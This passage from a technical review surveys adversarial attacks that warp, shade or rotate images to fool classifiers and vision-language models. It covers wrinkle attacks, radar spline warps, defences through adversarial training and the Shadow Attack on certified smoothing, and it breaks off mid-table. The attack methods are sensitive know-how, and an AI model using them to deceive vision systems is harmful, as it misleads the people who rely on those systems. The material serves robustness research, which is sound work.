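A variant labelled "random", which presumably skips the optimisation, still lowered accuracy to between 52 and 75 per cent. If it does skip that step, most of the drop in accuracy occurs without any search. Similarly, ten random rotations and shifts were often enough to fool the classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

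The small ripples generally did more damage by themselves than the large or medium ones, partly because the offset depends on the slope of the height map. A ripple with four times the frequency is four times as steep at the same height. The published settings don't give the range of frequencies, so they can't be converted into a displacement in pixels and compared with ADef's.

Hu and colleagues then gave the wrinkled images to vision-language models and had GPT-4 judge the output. Scores for how well captions matched the image fell by 17 to 40 points out of 100 across six models, and the share of questions answered correctly fell by 23 to 31 percentage points. One model answered that a parked fighter jet's engines were running, and another missed one of three animals.

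The six models, including LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, weren't used in the search, but each has an image encoder of the same type as the CLIP model that was. The result therefore shows that the damage carries over from one task to another, but it is weaker evidence about models with unrelated encoders. The six models are also small and date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to the leading models of 2026.

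### Movement and shading

After warping the image, Hu and colleagues multiply every pixel by a brightness factor that depends on the height of the wrinkle map. The factor is b at the lowest point and b + β at the highest, with b between 0.4 and 0.8 and β between 0.2 and 0.4. At the middle of these ranges, the lowest point keeps 60 per cent of its brightness and the highest 90 per cent, though Hu and colleagues call the change mild. Even at the gentlest setting, b = 0.8, the lowest point loses a fifth of its brightness. At the middle setting, a white pixel at the lowest point falls from 1 to 0.6, or by 102 steps out of 255, not counting any change caused by the warp.

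The illumination attack in the table changes the light without any warp. On OpenCLIP it came within three percentage points, or nine photographs, of the wrinkle attack. On EVA-CLIP the gap was 18 points, so the warp may well matter there, although the two attacks also use different light patterns. Hu and colleagues didn't test the warp by itself. Setting b to 1 and β to 0 would isolate the warp, and setting both strengths γ to zero would isolate the shading. Without these two tests, the loss of 32 to 54 points can be attributed only to the warp and shading together.

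Resampling can also change an image's texture. If stripes one pixel wide alternate between black and white, a half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation turns them all grey. A network that fails on the shifted image may be reacting to the blur rather than the new positions. *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025) cites similar artefacts as the main reason researchers seldom use elastic warps to train models on street scenes and satellite images.

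### Viewpoint and real surfaces

Hu and colleagues simulated the wrinkles in software rather than photographing a creased print, and a real crease would differ from their model in at least one respect. The simulation makes the crest of a fold brightest and the trough darkest, but the brightness of a matt surface depends on its angle to the light, not on its height. Under a distant lamp, a real crest and trough would be equally bright unless one lay in shadow.

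A photograph of a real fold wouldn't isolate the warp either, because folding also changes the shading. Suppose a lamp shines on a flat poster at 45 degrees, and a fold tilts part of the poster by 20 degrees. Seen from the front, the tilted part looks only 6 per cent narrower, but it becomes 28 per cent brighter if it tilts towards the lamp and 40 per cent darker if it tilts away. This is because brightness is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the light and the surface's perpendicular. A physical test would need light from all sides to keep the change in shading small.

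In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a single photograph of an object to generate three-dimensional transformations that mislead vision-language models. They report that they could reproduce the resulting views in the physical world, and that the views still misled the models when the background changed.

A change of viewpoint is only partly a deformation in the sense used here. If the scene is flat, like a road sign, a new viewpoint produces a homography with eight parameters. If a car turns, its far side comes into view, and no displacement field can produce that side because a field only rearranges intensities already in the picture. A certificate for every homography up to some size would therefore cover new views of the sign but not of the turning car.

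Light alone also works as a physical attack. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses triangular patches of light, which don't move anything in the image, and reports that they remain effective in real scenes. The paper describes its attack as the first physical one on vision-language models, though Ruan and colleagues had already reported their physical reproductions in 2024. The lighting attack's success is another reason to measure the effect of shading separately when a study combines it with a warp.

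### Warped radar images

The attack in *SRAW-Attack* does not change brightness directly, so its results are easier to attribute to the deformation. It targets classifiers that sort synthetic aperture radar images into ten types of military and other vehicles. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite.

The white-box attack divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and places one control point of a thin-plate spline in the centre of each cell, which gives it 18 numbers to choose. At each step, it averages the gradient over several warped versions of the image, because a single gradient can be noisy, and combines the average with the direction of earlier steps. It limits the movement of the central point, which sits on the vehicle, more tightly than that of the eight outer points.

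This division is based on a weakness of radar classifiers, which often rely on the ground around a vehicle as well as the vehicle. If the attacker moves only the ground, the vehicle should keep its label. However, the spline doesn't guarantee that only the ground moves. If the eight outer points turn about the centre by the same angle, the whole image turns, including the vehicle, even though the central point hasn't moved.

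Against eight undefended networks with 96 to 99.7 per cent accuracy on clean images, the attack succeeded 70.6 to 85.9 per cent of the time, averaging 78.6. ADef and stAdv succeeded far more often on photographs and digits, at 98 per cent or more. This gap is expected, because they adjust two offsets per pixel and this attack has only 18 parameters in total. The additive attacks in the comparison had lower average success rates than this attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard additive attack that takes many small steps and returns to the pixel budget after each one, reached 73.0 per cent.

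The comparison becomes more informative when the network has a defence. These are the success rates on a ResNet:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training with PGD | Randomised smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.1% | 48.3% | 77.0% | 46.2% |
| Spline warp | 81.7% | 63.0% | 79.7% | 78.6% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the noise PGD adds, but doesn't move the image's content. That would explain why it cut PGD's success rate by 33 percentage points and the warp's by only three. The smoothing result is weak evidence about deformations, since smoothing hardly hindered PGD either. These figures are attack success rates, not certified accuracies.

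The paper describes the warped images as visually subtle and supports this with automatic similarity measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is 30.1 decibels for the warp and 31.5 for PGD, which corresponds to typical root-mean-square pixel changes of about 8/255 and 7/255. By this measure, the warp changes the images slightly more than PGD does. The warp scored better than PGD on two other measures, which compare structure and visual features.

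These experiments all used stored images. A radar system computes its picture from the timing and phase of echoes, so nobody can produce the warp by bending a printed sheet or tilting a camera. *SRAW-Attack* calls a physical version challenging but suggests that a jammer sending false echoes might one day achieve it.

### Segmentation, where the correct answer moves

Deforming an image normally leaves its correct class label unchanged, but it deforms the correct answer for segmentation in the same way as the image. This answer, called the ground-truth mask, marks every pixel that belongs to an object.

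An evaluation that leaves the mask in place when the image is deformed would give even a perfect model too low a score, especially on thin objects. If an attacker shifts a cable four pixels wide sideways by two pixels, an exact outline of the shifted cable shares only two of six columns with the old mask, an overlap of 33 per cent. For an object 50 pixels wide, the same shift would leave an overlap of 92 per cent.

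Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, avoid this by resampling the mask with the same displacement field as the image. They use deformations to train SAM2, a general segmentation model from Meta that outlines whatever object a user clicks on. A second network takes the image features and the object's mask as input and predicts an offset for every pixel, up to a fixed limit. It learns to increase SAM2's error while SAM2's mask decoder, which draws the outline, learns to reduce it. A third network, trained in the same way, changes the objects' colours.

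Zhou and colleagues trained on one collection of videos and tested on 23 other datasets. The score combines mask overlap with outline accuracy, and 100 is perfect. Every row uses the same redesigned mask decoder.

| Altered images in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9 |
| PGD noise | 79.9 |
| Learned deformations only | 80.4 |
| Learned colour changes only | 80.7 |
| Random noise | 80.8 |
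| Deformations and colour changes | 81.6 |

Measured separately here, the deformations added about half a point, less than random noise did. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos raised the released SAM2's score from 67.7 to 79.7.

The larger benefit was in the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues measure how often the model is either right and confident or wrong and uncertain. Random uncertainty estimates score about 50. The combined training raised the score from 55.4 to 63.7 on the new datasets, but lowered it from 86.9 to 81.6 on the kind of images used in training. Their main comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from colour and how much from deformation.

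The study shows that learned deformations can help a model with unfamiliar images. It doesn't measure how well the trained model withstands a deformation attack, because the test images were undeformed.

### A deformation meant to change the label

*AutoFFS* describes a system to help plan facial feminisation surgery, which reshapes the bones of the face and is part of gender affirmation for many transgender women. The system deforms a scan of a patient's skull until classifiers trained to tell male from female skulls classify it as female. The deformed skull then suggests which bones to alter and by how much. An attack usually aims to change a classifier's output without changing how a person would classify the image. If this method works as intended, a person should also see the deformed skull as female, so it isn't an adversarial example.

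The deformation uses a 32 × 32 × 32 lattice of control points with three coordinates each, or 98,304 numbers in total, though the system keeps the back half of the volume fixed. The optimisation has white-box access to six classifiers. Two others, used only for testing, changed their answer on every test skull. When the optimisation used only the best classifier, about 71 per cent of the answers changed.

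Eleven people then judged the sex of real and deformed skulls without being told which were which. They correctly identified the sex of 81 per cent of the real ones. They assigned deformed skulls the intended new sex in 63 per cent of cases, whereas the test classifiers did so every time. When raters saw the same skull more than once, they contradicted themselves more often if it was deformed, which suggests that many of the deformed skulls looked ambiguous.

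With the spline and the smoothness penalties, the largest changes fell on the chin, brow ridges, forehead and cheekbones, where male and female skulls are known to differ. Without them, the optimisation produced noise-like patterns that merely fooled the classifiers. A smooth deformation can change an object's correct label if the label depends on shape. The same problem arose on a small scale with ADef, where some digits took on features of the target digit.

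### Checking that the label survives

A success rate counts changed predictions, so it can't distinguish a misclassification from a correct label for an object that the attack has changed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, separates these cases by counting an image as an attack only if most people give it the same label as the original and the model gives it a different one. People must also not find the altered images noticeably more "modified" than real ones.

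As with stAdv's photographs, people can notice a change and still recognise the object. They may also miss a change that alters what the image shows, such as a slight bend that closes the top of a 4 and turns it into a 9.

Fazlija and colleagues tested only whether people notice that an image has been altered. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The six attacks changed colours or regenerated the image with a diffusion model, and none was a pure warp. Real photographs averaged between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on the experiment, and altered ones between −0.5 and −1.7. For every attack, the difference between the average ratings of real and altered photographs was far above the permitted 0.2.

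Fazlija and colleagues' statistical method is also useful for deformations. They fix the largest acceptable difference between real and altered images in advance, then test whether the data rule out a larger one. A study that only finds no significant difference may have had too few raters to detect one.

Their results also cast doubt on automated substitutes for human raters. GPT-4o gave the images from one diffusion attack an average of +0.5, while people gave them −0.5. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge how natural their wrinkled images looked, and even it scored them at 2.3 to 2.7, compared with 3.65 for the clean photographs. None of the 15 automatic similarity measures that Fazlija and colleagues compared with human ratings was a reliable guide either, which also weakens the case in *SRAW-Attack* that its changes are subtle.

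For a deformation attack, the more important test is to show people the deformed images without the originals and ask what they depict. Participants in the stAdv user study instead chose which picture looked more realistic. The skull study comes closest to this test, because its raters named the class and also judged real skulls, which gave their ordinary error rate.

Such a test needn't be large. If people name 95 per cent of the original images correctly and the deformation doesn't affect their accuracy, about 330 independent judgements of original images and 330 of deformed ones would give a 90 per cent chance of ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A real study would need more, because judgements by the same person aren't fully independent. Fazlija and colleagues collected 5,000 ratings from 50 people for each of the three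 diffusion attacks, and they put the cost of such a study at about £215.

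## What pixel-norm adversarial training does against deformations

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce. For additive perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget ε, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

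where θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss.

Adversarial training can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so it approximates it, usually with PGD, the additive attack from the radar tests. Each step of PGD moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. *Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) uses common settings for CIFAR-10. It takes seven steps of 2/255 and limits the total change to each pixel to 8/255.

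Pixel-norm adversarial training uses only images inside the norm ball, and most deformations of a sharp picture lie outside that ball. Any protection against them would have to come from features that the network learned for another purpose. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this happens.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues ran their rotation and shift attacks on both standard and ℓ∞-trained networks. The table lists the accuracy under each attack.

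| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 81.2% | 62.7% | 33.2% |
| Worst of ten random | 73.3% | 51.2% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8% | 34.1% | 66.2% | 59.0% |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0% | 72.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
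| Grid, both | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, pixel-norm training made the network far more fragile to shifts. Accuracy under shifts alone fell from 89.8 to 34.1 per cent, while accuracy under rotations alone hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the training made little difference. Of the images each network classified correctly before deformation, 7.5 per cent stayed correctly classified across the full grid for the ℓ∞-trained network, against 3.0 per cent for the standard network. Comparing these shares is fairer than comparing raw accuracy because the ℓ∞-trained network has a lower clean accuracy.

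Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, repeated the test on 1,000 images per dataset. Their ℓ∞-trained networks kept about 0.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The standard networks kept 0.0 and 5.9 per cent, so pixel-norm training could not have reduced robustness on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues used a different MNIST network, which averages its features over the whole image before choosing a label. This probably helped their standard version with shifts. Both groups agree that ℓ∞ training leaves a network almost defenceless against a thorough search over rotations and shifts.

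*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Earlier work had built a training set that keeps only the image features a PGD-trained network relies on, and had found that ordinary training on this set gives some robustness to added noise. The 2020 paper found that this robustness does not extend to spatial attacks. Accuracy under every spatial attack stayed far below clean accuracy for every architecture tested.

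### Dense displacement fields

Xiao and colleagues showed stAdv images to networks with three kinds of adversarial training, all based on ℓ∞ noise. The stAdv images fooled these networks 28 to 50 per cent of the time. Two additive attacks did much worse: FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and C&W, which searches for a small perturbation by optimisation. Their success rates ran from about 1 to 23 per cent. (The text of the paper puts them below 10 per cent, but its table goes up to 22.8.)

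The paper's wording indicates that Xiao and colleagues made all these images on the undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. The figures therefore measure how well the images transfer, not what an attacker with access to the defended network could do. The comparison also favours stAdv, because the additive images stayed within the budget used in training, while the displacement fields had no limit.

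Alaifari and colleagues attacked the defended networks directly and found that, on MNIST, PGD training did protect against deformations. It cut ADef's success rate from over 99 per cent to 6.7 per cent on one network and 20.4 per cent on the other. Training on ADef's own deformations protected the networks less. ADef still succeeded 54.2 and 45.1 per cent of the time, and PGD succeeded every time. They want similar tests on ImageNet before drawing a firm conclusion.

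ADef training may have done poorly because ADef stops as soon as the label changes. Its images lie just beyond the decision boundary, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss for all its steps. Training on images that are barely misclassified may move the boundary only a little.

Zhang and Wang also attacked defended networks directly. They used a dense field that moves each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels, about 1 per cent of the image width, with no penalty on roughness. The search works like PGD, except that each step moves every offset a fixed distance in its own best direction.

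| Dataset | Standard network | PGD-trained network | Clean accuracy of the PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 45.6% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 24.6% | 59.9% |
| SVHN | 7.3% | 76.7% | 93.9% |

PGD training helps against deformations, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still makes the network misclassify 47 per cent of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. The training helped less against the spline warp in the radar study.

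### Why the results differ

Differences in how far the deformations exceed the pixel budget explain much of the disagreement. If two neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1, a displacement of 0.3 pixels changes the intensity by about 0.03, which is just within the budget of 8/255. Zhang and Wang's displacement fields therefore exceed the budget only where neighbouring pixels differ by more than roughly 0.1. Over much of a photograph, their attack amounts to additive noise of the kind the network was trained on. A 30-degree rotation, by contrast, moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 11 pixels, which puts the rotated image far outside the budget.

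In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) measured both effects on the same networks, averaging accuracy over several attack strengths. Their rotation attack may also shear and scale the image.

| Dataset | Dense field: standard → PGD-trained | Rotation and shift: standard → PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.4 → 38.2 | 16.7 → 12.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3 → 72.3 | 57.3 → 18.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 34.6 → 88.0 | 49.7 → 21.7 |

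As they trained with more PGD steps, robustness to dense fields rose steadily, while robustness to rotations and shifts tended to fall. They explain this with maps of how strongly the output depends on each pixel. Networks trained on noise or dense fields depend mostly on the outlines of objects, whereas networks trained on rotations depend on many more pixels.

The fall in the last column may be due more to the attack than to the networks, because Sun, Li and Lin search for rotations with gradients, which can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues' grid search finds that both networks are almost equally fragile. Yet their gradient attack, like Sun, Li and Lin's, suggests that ℓ∞ training does great harm, with accuracy under attack falling from 62.7 to 33.2 per cent. Gradients work better on the ℓ∞-trained network, perhaps because adversarial training makes its loss smoother.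 On MNIST, the gradient attack is misleading in the opposite direction. It shows no loss of robustness, although the grid search reduces accuracy to 1.2 per cent.

A weak search may also partly explain why ADef fails on PGD-trained MNIST networks. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of such a network had learned thresholds that filter out any intensity below about 0.3, the training budget. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so small changes to them don't affect the output and the gradient there is zero. This effect, which Tramèr and Boneh call gradient masking, caused gradient-based attacks in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms to fail, but attacks that don't use gradients still fooled the network.

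ADef depends on the same gradients, so at a black pixel beside a pen stroke, it can't detect that moving the stroke onto that pixel would matter. The thresholds also give some real protection, since an edge can move by up to about 0.3 pixels before the new intensity passes the threshold. It is unclear how much of the drop to 6.7 per cent comes from this protection and how much from gradient masking.

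The shift results suggest that masking plays some part. ADef may move a pixel by up to 3 pixels, so a 3-pixel horizontal shift is within its limit. Shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis fooled the ℓ∞-trained network of Engstrom and colleagues on about two thirds of the digits. Some of those were diagonal shifts beyond ADef's limit, and the networks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A grid search over shifts on the networks that Alaifari and colleagues trained would settle whether masking plays a part.

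The results also depend on the dataset. Thresholding pixel intensities is a good defence for black-and-white digits but useless for photographs, where intermediate intensities carry information. Nearly all these experiments used convolutional networks, and most used images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, so they are weak evidence about adversarially trained vision transformers or CLIP encoders.

### Training on the deformations themselves

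The simplest defence against rotations and shifts is to apply a random one to each training image. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with worst-of-ten training, which draws ten random transformations, runs the network on each, and trains on the one with the highest loss. They estimate that worst-of-ten training takes about six times as long as standard training. The table gives accuracy under the full grid search.

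| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random transformations | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Best combination with voting | 98% | 82% | 56% |

Training with random transformations nearly solves the problem on MNIST but barely helps on ImageNet, where it also lowers clean accuracy from 76.0 to 66.0 per cent. Worst-of-ten training keeps clean accuracy at 76.1 per cent and raises accuracy under attack by 20 points.

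The advantage makes sense if harmful transformations are rare, because ten random draws are much more likely than a single draw to include one. Engstrom and colleagues expect a better search to help further, but searching a full grid of 775 transformations for every training image would be far too slow. They also consider worst-of-ten training more effective than the ManiFool fine-tuning described earlier, and attribute the difference to the difficulty gradient methods have with rotations.

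Voting happens when the network is in use. The system makes several copies of the incoming image, randomly rotates each by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5 per cent, and returns the most common label. This helps because a typical transformation does much less damage than the worst one, so the random changes tend to move the image away from the position the attacker chose.

Voting works well only if the network can already handle rotated images. On CIFAR-10 with standard training, voting raised accuracy under attack only from 2.8 to 7.9 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 92.6 to 80.4 per cent. If the attacker rotates an image by 30 degrees, voting may rotate it by another 15, which takes it beyond the range used in training. Training on a wider range of rotations, up to 40 degrees, therefore helps. With worst-of-ten training on this range, accuracy under attack was 71.2 per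 cent without voting and 81.5 per cent with it, and voting also raised clean accuracy from 91.0 to 93.4 per cent.

These defences can depend on details unrelated to geometry. Rotating an image leaves empty corners that have to be filled. Networks trained with black corners did significantly worse on images whose corners were filled with a mirrored copy of the picture, and vice versa. Training with both kinds of filling roughly restored the better result in each case.

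Other researchers have changed the loss or the network. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) claims that an added penalty can improve clean accuracy as well as robustness. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that networks whose internal features rotate with the image were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

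Training only on rotations and shifts does not protect a network against adversarial noise. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained this way had 0.0 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

Training a network against one of these attacks doesn't protect it from the other, so several researchers have asked whether any network could resist both. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no network can do so in one artificial task.

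The task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, and d weak features with mean yα/√d and standard deviation 1. If α = 2 and d = 10,000, the strong feature has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the right class 97.7 per cent of the time. A single weak feature, with a mean of ±0.02, predicts the class barely better than chance. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is as reliable as the strong feature's.

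An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02, so that the weak features match those of the other class. The strong feature barely changes, so a classifier must rely on it to resist such noise.

A rotation or shift has the opposite effect. Rearranging the weak features changes nothing, because they are statistically alike, but the attacker can hide the strong feature in any of N positions among them. Shifts of up to 3 pixels each way give N = 49. If a classifier adds up the values at those 49 positions, the strong feature contributes a signal of about 1 against noise of about 7, so the classifier is right only about 56 per cent of the time. To resist shifts, it must use the weak features.

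The theorem shows that, for any classifier, the average of the error rate under noise and the error rate under rotations and shifts is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Guessing has an error rate of ½. Tramèr and Boneh point out that real images are much more complicated than this task, so the theorem does not prove that the same conflict is inevitable in practice.

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for random rather than worst-case transformations. In the paper's task, the weak features form a pattern of positive and negative means, and a rotation shifts this pattern. The strong feature stays in place and agrees with the label with probability p. The pixel budget, given in the supplement, is 4/√d, which is just enough to reverse the sign of every weak mean.

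If a classifier's accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is at least 1 − η, its accuracy under the pixel attack is at most

1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

For p = 0.6 and 90 per cent accuracy on rotated inputs, the limit is 40 per cent.

Accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is a form of ordinary accuracy, measured on a wider set of test images. The proof builds on an older trade-off between accuracy and pixel robustness, and Kamath and colleagues accept that their results can also be read that way. However, they show that the rotated inputs add something, because in their task the best classifier for upright inputs is at least 97 per cent accurate on those but at most 85 per cent accurate on rotated ones.

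The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet. Training on larger random rotations, up to 180 degrees, made the networks' predictions more stable under rotation but less stable under PGD. Training on PGD with larger budgets had the opposite effect. Training for one and then the other didn't produce both kinds of robustness, because the network lost the first while learning the second.

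The figures from Engstrom and colleagues fit this pattern on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under one random transformation was 66 per cent of clean accuracy for the standard network and 73 per cent for the ℓ∞-trained one. The two studies used different ranges and measures, but a universal trade-off should still appear in both.

### Training for both

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on noise together with rotations and shifts. The "average" method trains on both attacked versions of each image, and the "max" method trains only on the one with the higher loss. The table shows average accuracy over the two attacks and accuracy when the attacker can choose the more harmful one for each image. The last row shows what a network would achieve if it matched each specialised network on the attack that network was trained against, and if its errors under the two attacks fell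 on the same images as far as possible.

| Training | MNIST, average | MNIST, attacker's choice | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 45.8% | 0.2% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Both, "average" | 87.3% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 87.6% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 65.7% |
| No trade-off | 93.0% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

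Training against both attacks lowers accuracy by about 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with the ideal, when the attacker can choose between them. This trade-off is much milder than the one in the theorem, where robustness to one attack rules out robustness to the other and no classifier does much better than guessing on average.

Some of the remaining loss of accuracy may come from the training method. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a system could check for these and pass each image to whichever specialised network suits it. Tramèr and Boneh note that this would reach the ideal average, but their jointly trained network didn't learn to do it. That network classified all its training images correctly, so it falls short on new images.

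Zhang and Wang go further and dispute the view that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. They train on images that carry a dense displacement field and additive noise at once, so the inner maximum runs over both:

max over τ and δ of L(x^τ + δ, y; θ), with the longest offset in τ at most 0.3 pixels and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

Each attack step first updates the field, then deforms the image again and updates the noise. On CIFAR-10, with several attack steps per training image, the accuracies were:

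| Training | No attack | Noise | Field | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Field | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |

Training on deformation fields gave some protection against noise, whereas a standard network has none, and joint training beat noise training even against noise. These results are inconsistent with a strict trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to deformations, at least for small dense fields. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the jointly trained network made three times as many passes through the data, used softened labels, and lost nine points of clean accuracy.

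Zhang and Wang's preferred version takes only one attack step per image and appears much better, with 92.1 per cent clean accuracy and 64.0 per cent against noise. But the 64.0 per cent comes from a 20-step PGD attack, and it drops to 52.7 per cent with 100 steps. A stronger attack might lower it further.

Sun, Li and Lin recalculate the weights of the combined losses throughout training, choosing those that keep the weighted losses as close to one another as possible while the losses under attack add up to a fixed target. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness to noise, dense fields and rotations by only 0.5 to 2 points each over plain averaging. But when they doubled the noise budget to 16/255, clean accuracy was 71.7 per cent with the adjusted weights and 56.4 per cent with averaging, with similar robustness to noise and fields. Kamath and colleagues instead make both attacks gradually harder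 during training, and report a consistently better balance than with the simpler combinations they tried.

### Attacks that combine noise and deformation

An attacker can combine pixel noise with deformations. Engstrom and colleagues found that when they added PGD noise to rotated and shifted images, the drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone.

Tramèr and Boneh tested a weaker attacker, who has to divide one budget between deformation and noise. For a given β between 0 and 1, the attacker may use rotations of up to 30β degrees, shifts of up to 3β pixels and noise of up to (1 − β)ε. With β = ½ on CIFAR-10, where they set ε to 4/255, this allows 15 degrees, 1.5 pixels and 2/255. This attacker still lowered the accuracy of the "max" networks from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent on MNIST and from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. Splitting the budget between ℓ∞ and ℓ1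 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

The artificial task helps explain the difference. For a linear classifier, the harm from noise is proportional to its budget, so combining two kinds of noise at half budget each is never worse than using the more harmful kind alone at full budget. Shifts don't follow this rule. The attacker does the most harm by swapping the strong feature with the lowest of the N values around it. The lowest of 49 standard normal values averages about −2.2, and the lowest of 24 about −1.9. Halving the range of the shift therefore reduces its harm only a little, and leaves the attacker half the noise budget to use as well.

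## What a pixel-norm certificate does not tell the user

Adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, so a user who wants a guarantee may choose a classifier that issues certificates. Each certificate applies to a single input, although people often call the whole classifier a "certified model". For example, the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues was wrong or had no certificate at radius 0.5 on about half of the test images.

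Even if an image has a certificate, its label may be wrong, and someone may already have altered the image.

### Changes outside the certified set

A certificate in one norm can give very little protection in another. Suppose a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255. The certificate covers a change of eight steps to all 150,528 values, which has an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2, but not a change of nine steps to a single value, which has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.035. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the general conversion between norms in *Position*, a paper on the security value of certificates, and warn that an attacker can exploit the mismatch.

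They also consider rotations and shifts unlikely to fall within the usual pixel-norm sets, which agrees with the earlier calculations for a sharp edge. Even so, a classifier may withstand changes that its certificate doesn't cover.

The radar study tested this directly. Smoothing barely reduced the success rate of the spline warp, but it barely reduced that of additive noise either, and the figures don't separate images with a large certified radius from those with a small one or none.

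A more informative test would start with certified images, deform them, and record the smoothed classifier's label. With 1,000 noisy copies per vote, the grid of 775 rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used would take 775,000 runs of the base network per image. Ten random transformations would take only 10,000 runs, and on ordinary photographs they already find many of the errors.

### Large radii for wrong labels

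The smoothing formula calculates the radius from the noise level and the vote shares of the two leading classes, without using the correct label. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a black swan image receive the label "hook", the formula gives "hook" the same radius that "black swan" would have received with the same vote shares.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack to produce such images. An ordinary attack can stop just beyond the decision boundary, where the votes are nearly tied and the radius is close to zero. The Shadow Attack continues until the wrong class wins by a wide margin. This requires a larger change, so the attack drops the pixel budget and uses three penalties to keep the change inconspicuous. For a chosen wrong label, it minimises

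L(x + δ) + λ_c C(δ) + λ_tv TV(δ) + λ_s Dissim(δ).

L is the average loss for the wrong label over 400 noisy copies, so it falls as more copies receive that label. TV is the total variation of the added values, whereas stAdv applied total variation to displacements. This term favours smooth changes but does not penalise uniform ones. Brightening every value by 0.05 adds a change with no total variation, although its ℓ2 norm on the colour photograph is about 19. The term C therefore penalises the average size of the change in each colour channel. Dissim penalises differences between the red, green and blue changes, so the attack mostly makes areas lighter or darker without altering their hue.

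The attack runs 300 gradient steps for each wrong label and keeps the best result. For ImageNet, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target labels to save computation. They attacked images on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer rather than abstaining because the vote was too close. The attack succeeded on all of these images when the three colour channels could change separately, and on 98.5 per cent when the channels had to change together.

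The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered images with those of the attacked ones.

| Images | Noise level σ | Unaltered | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
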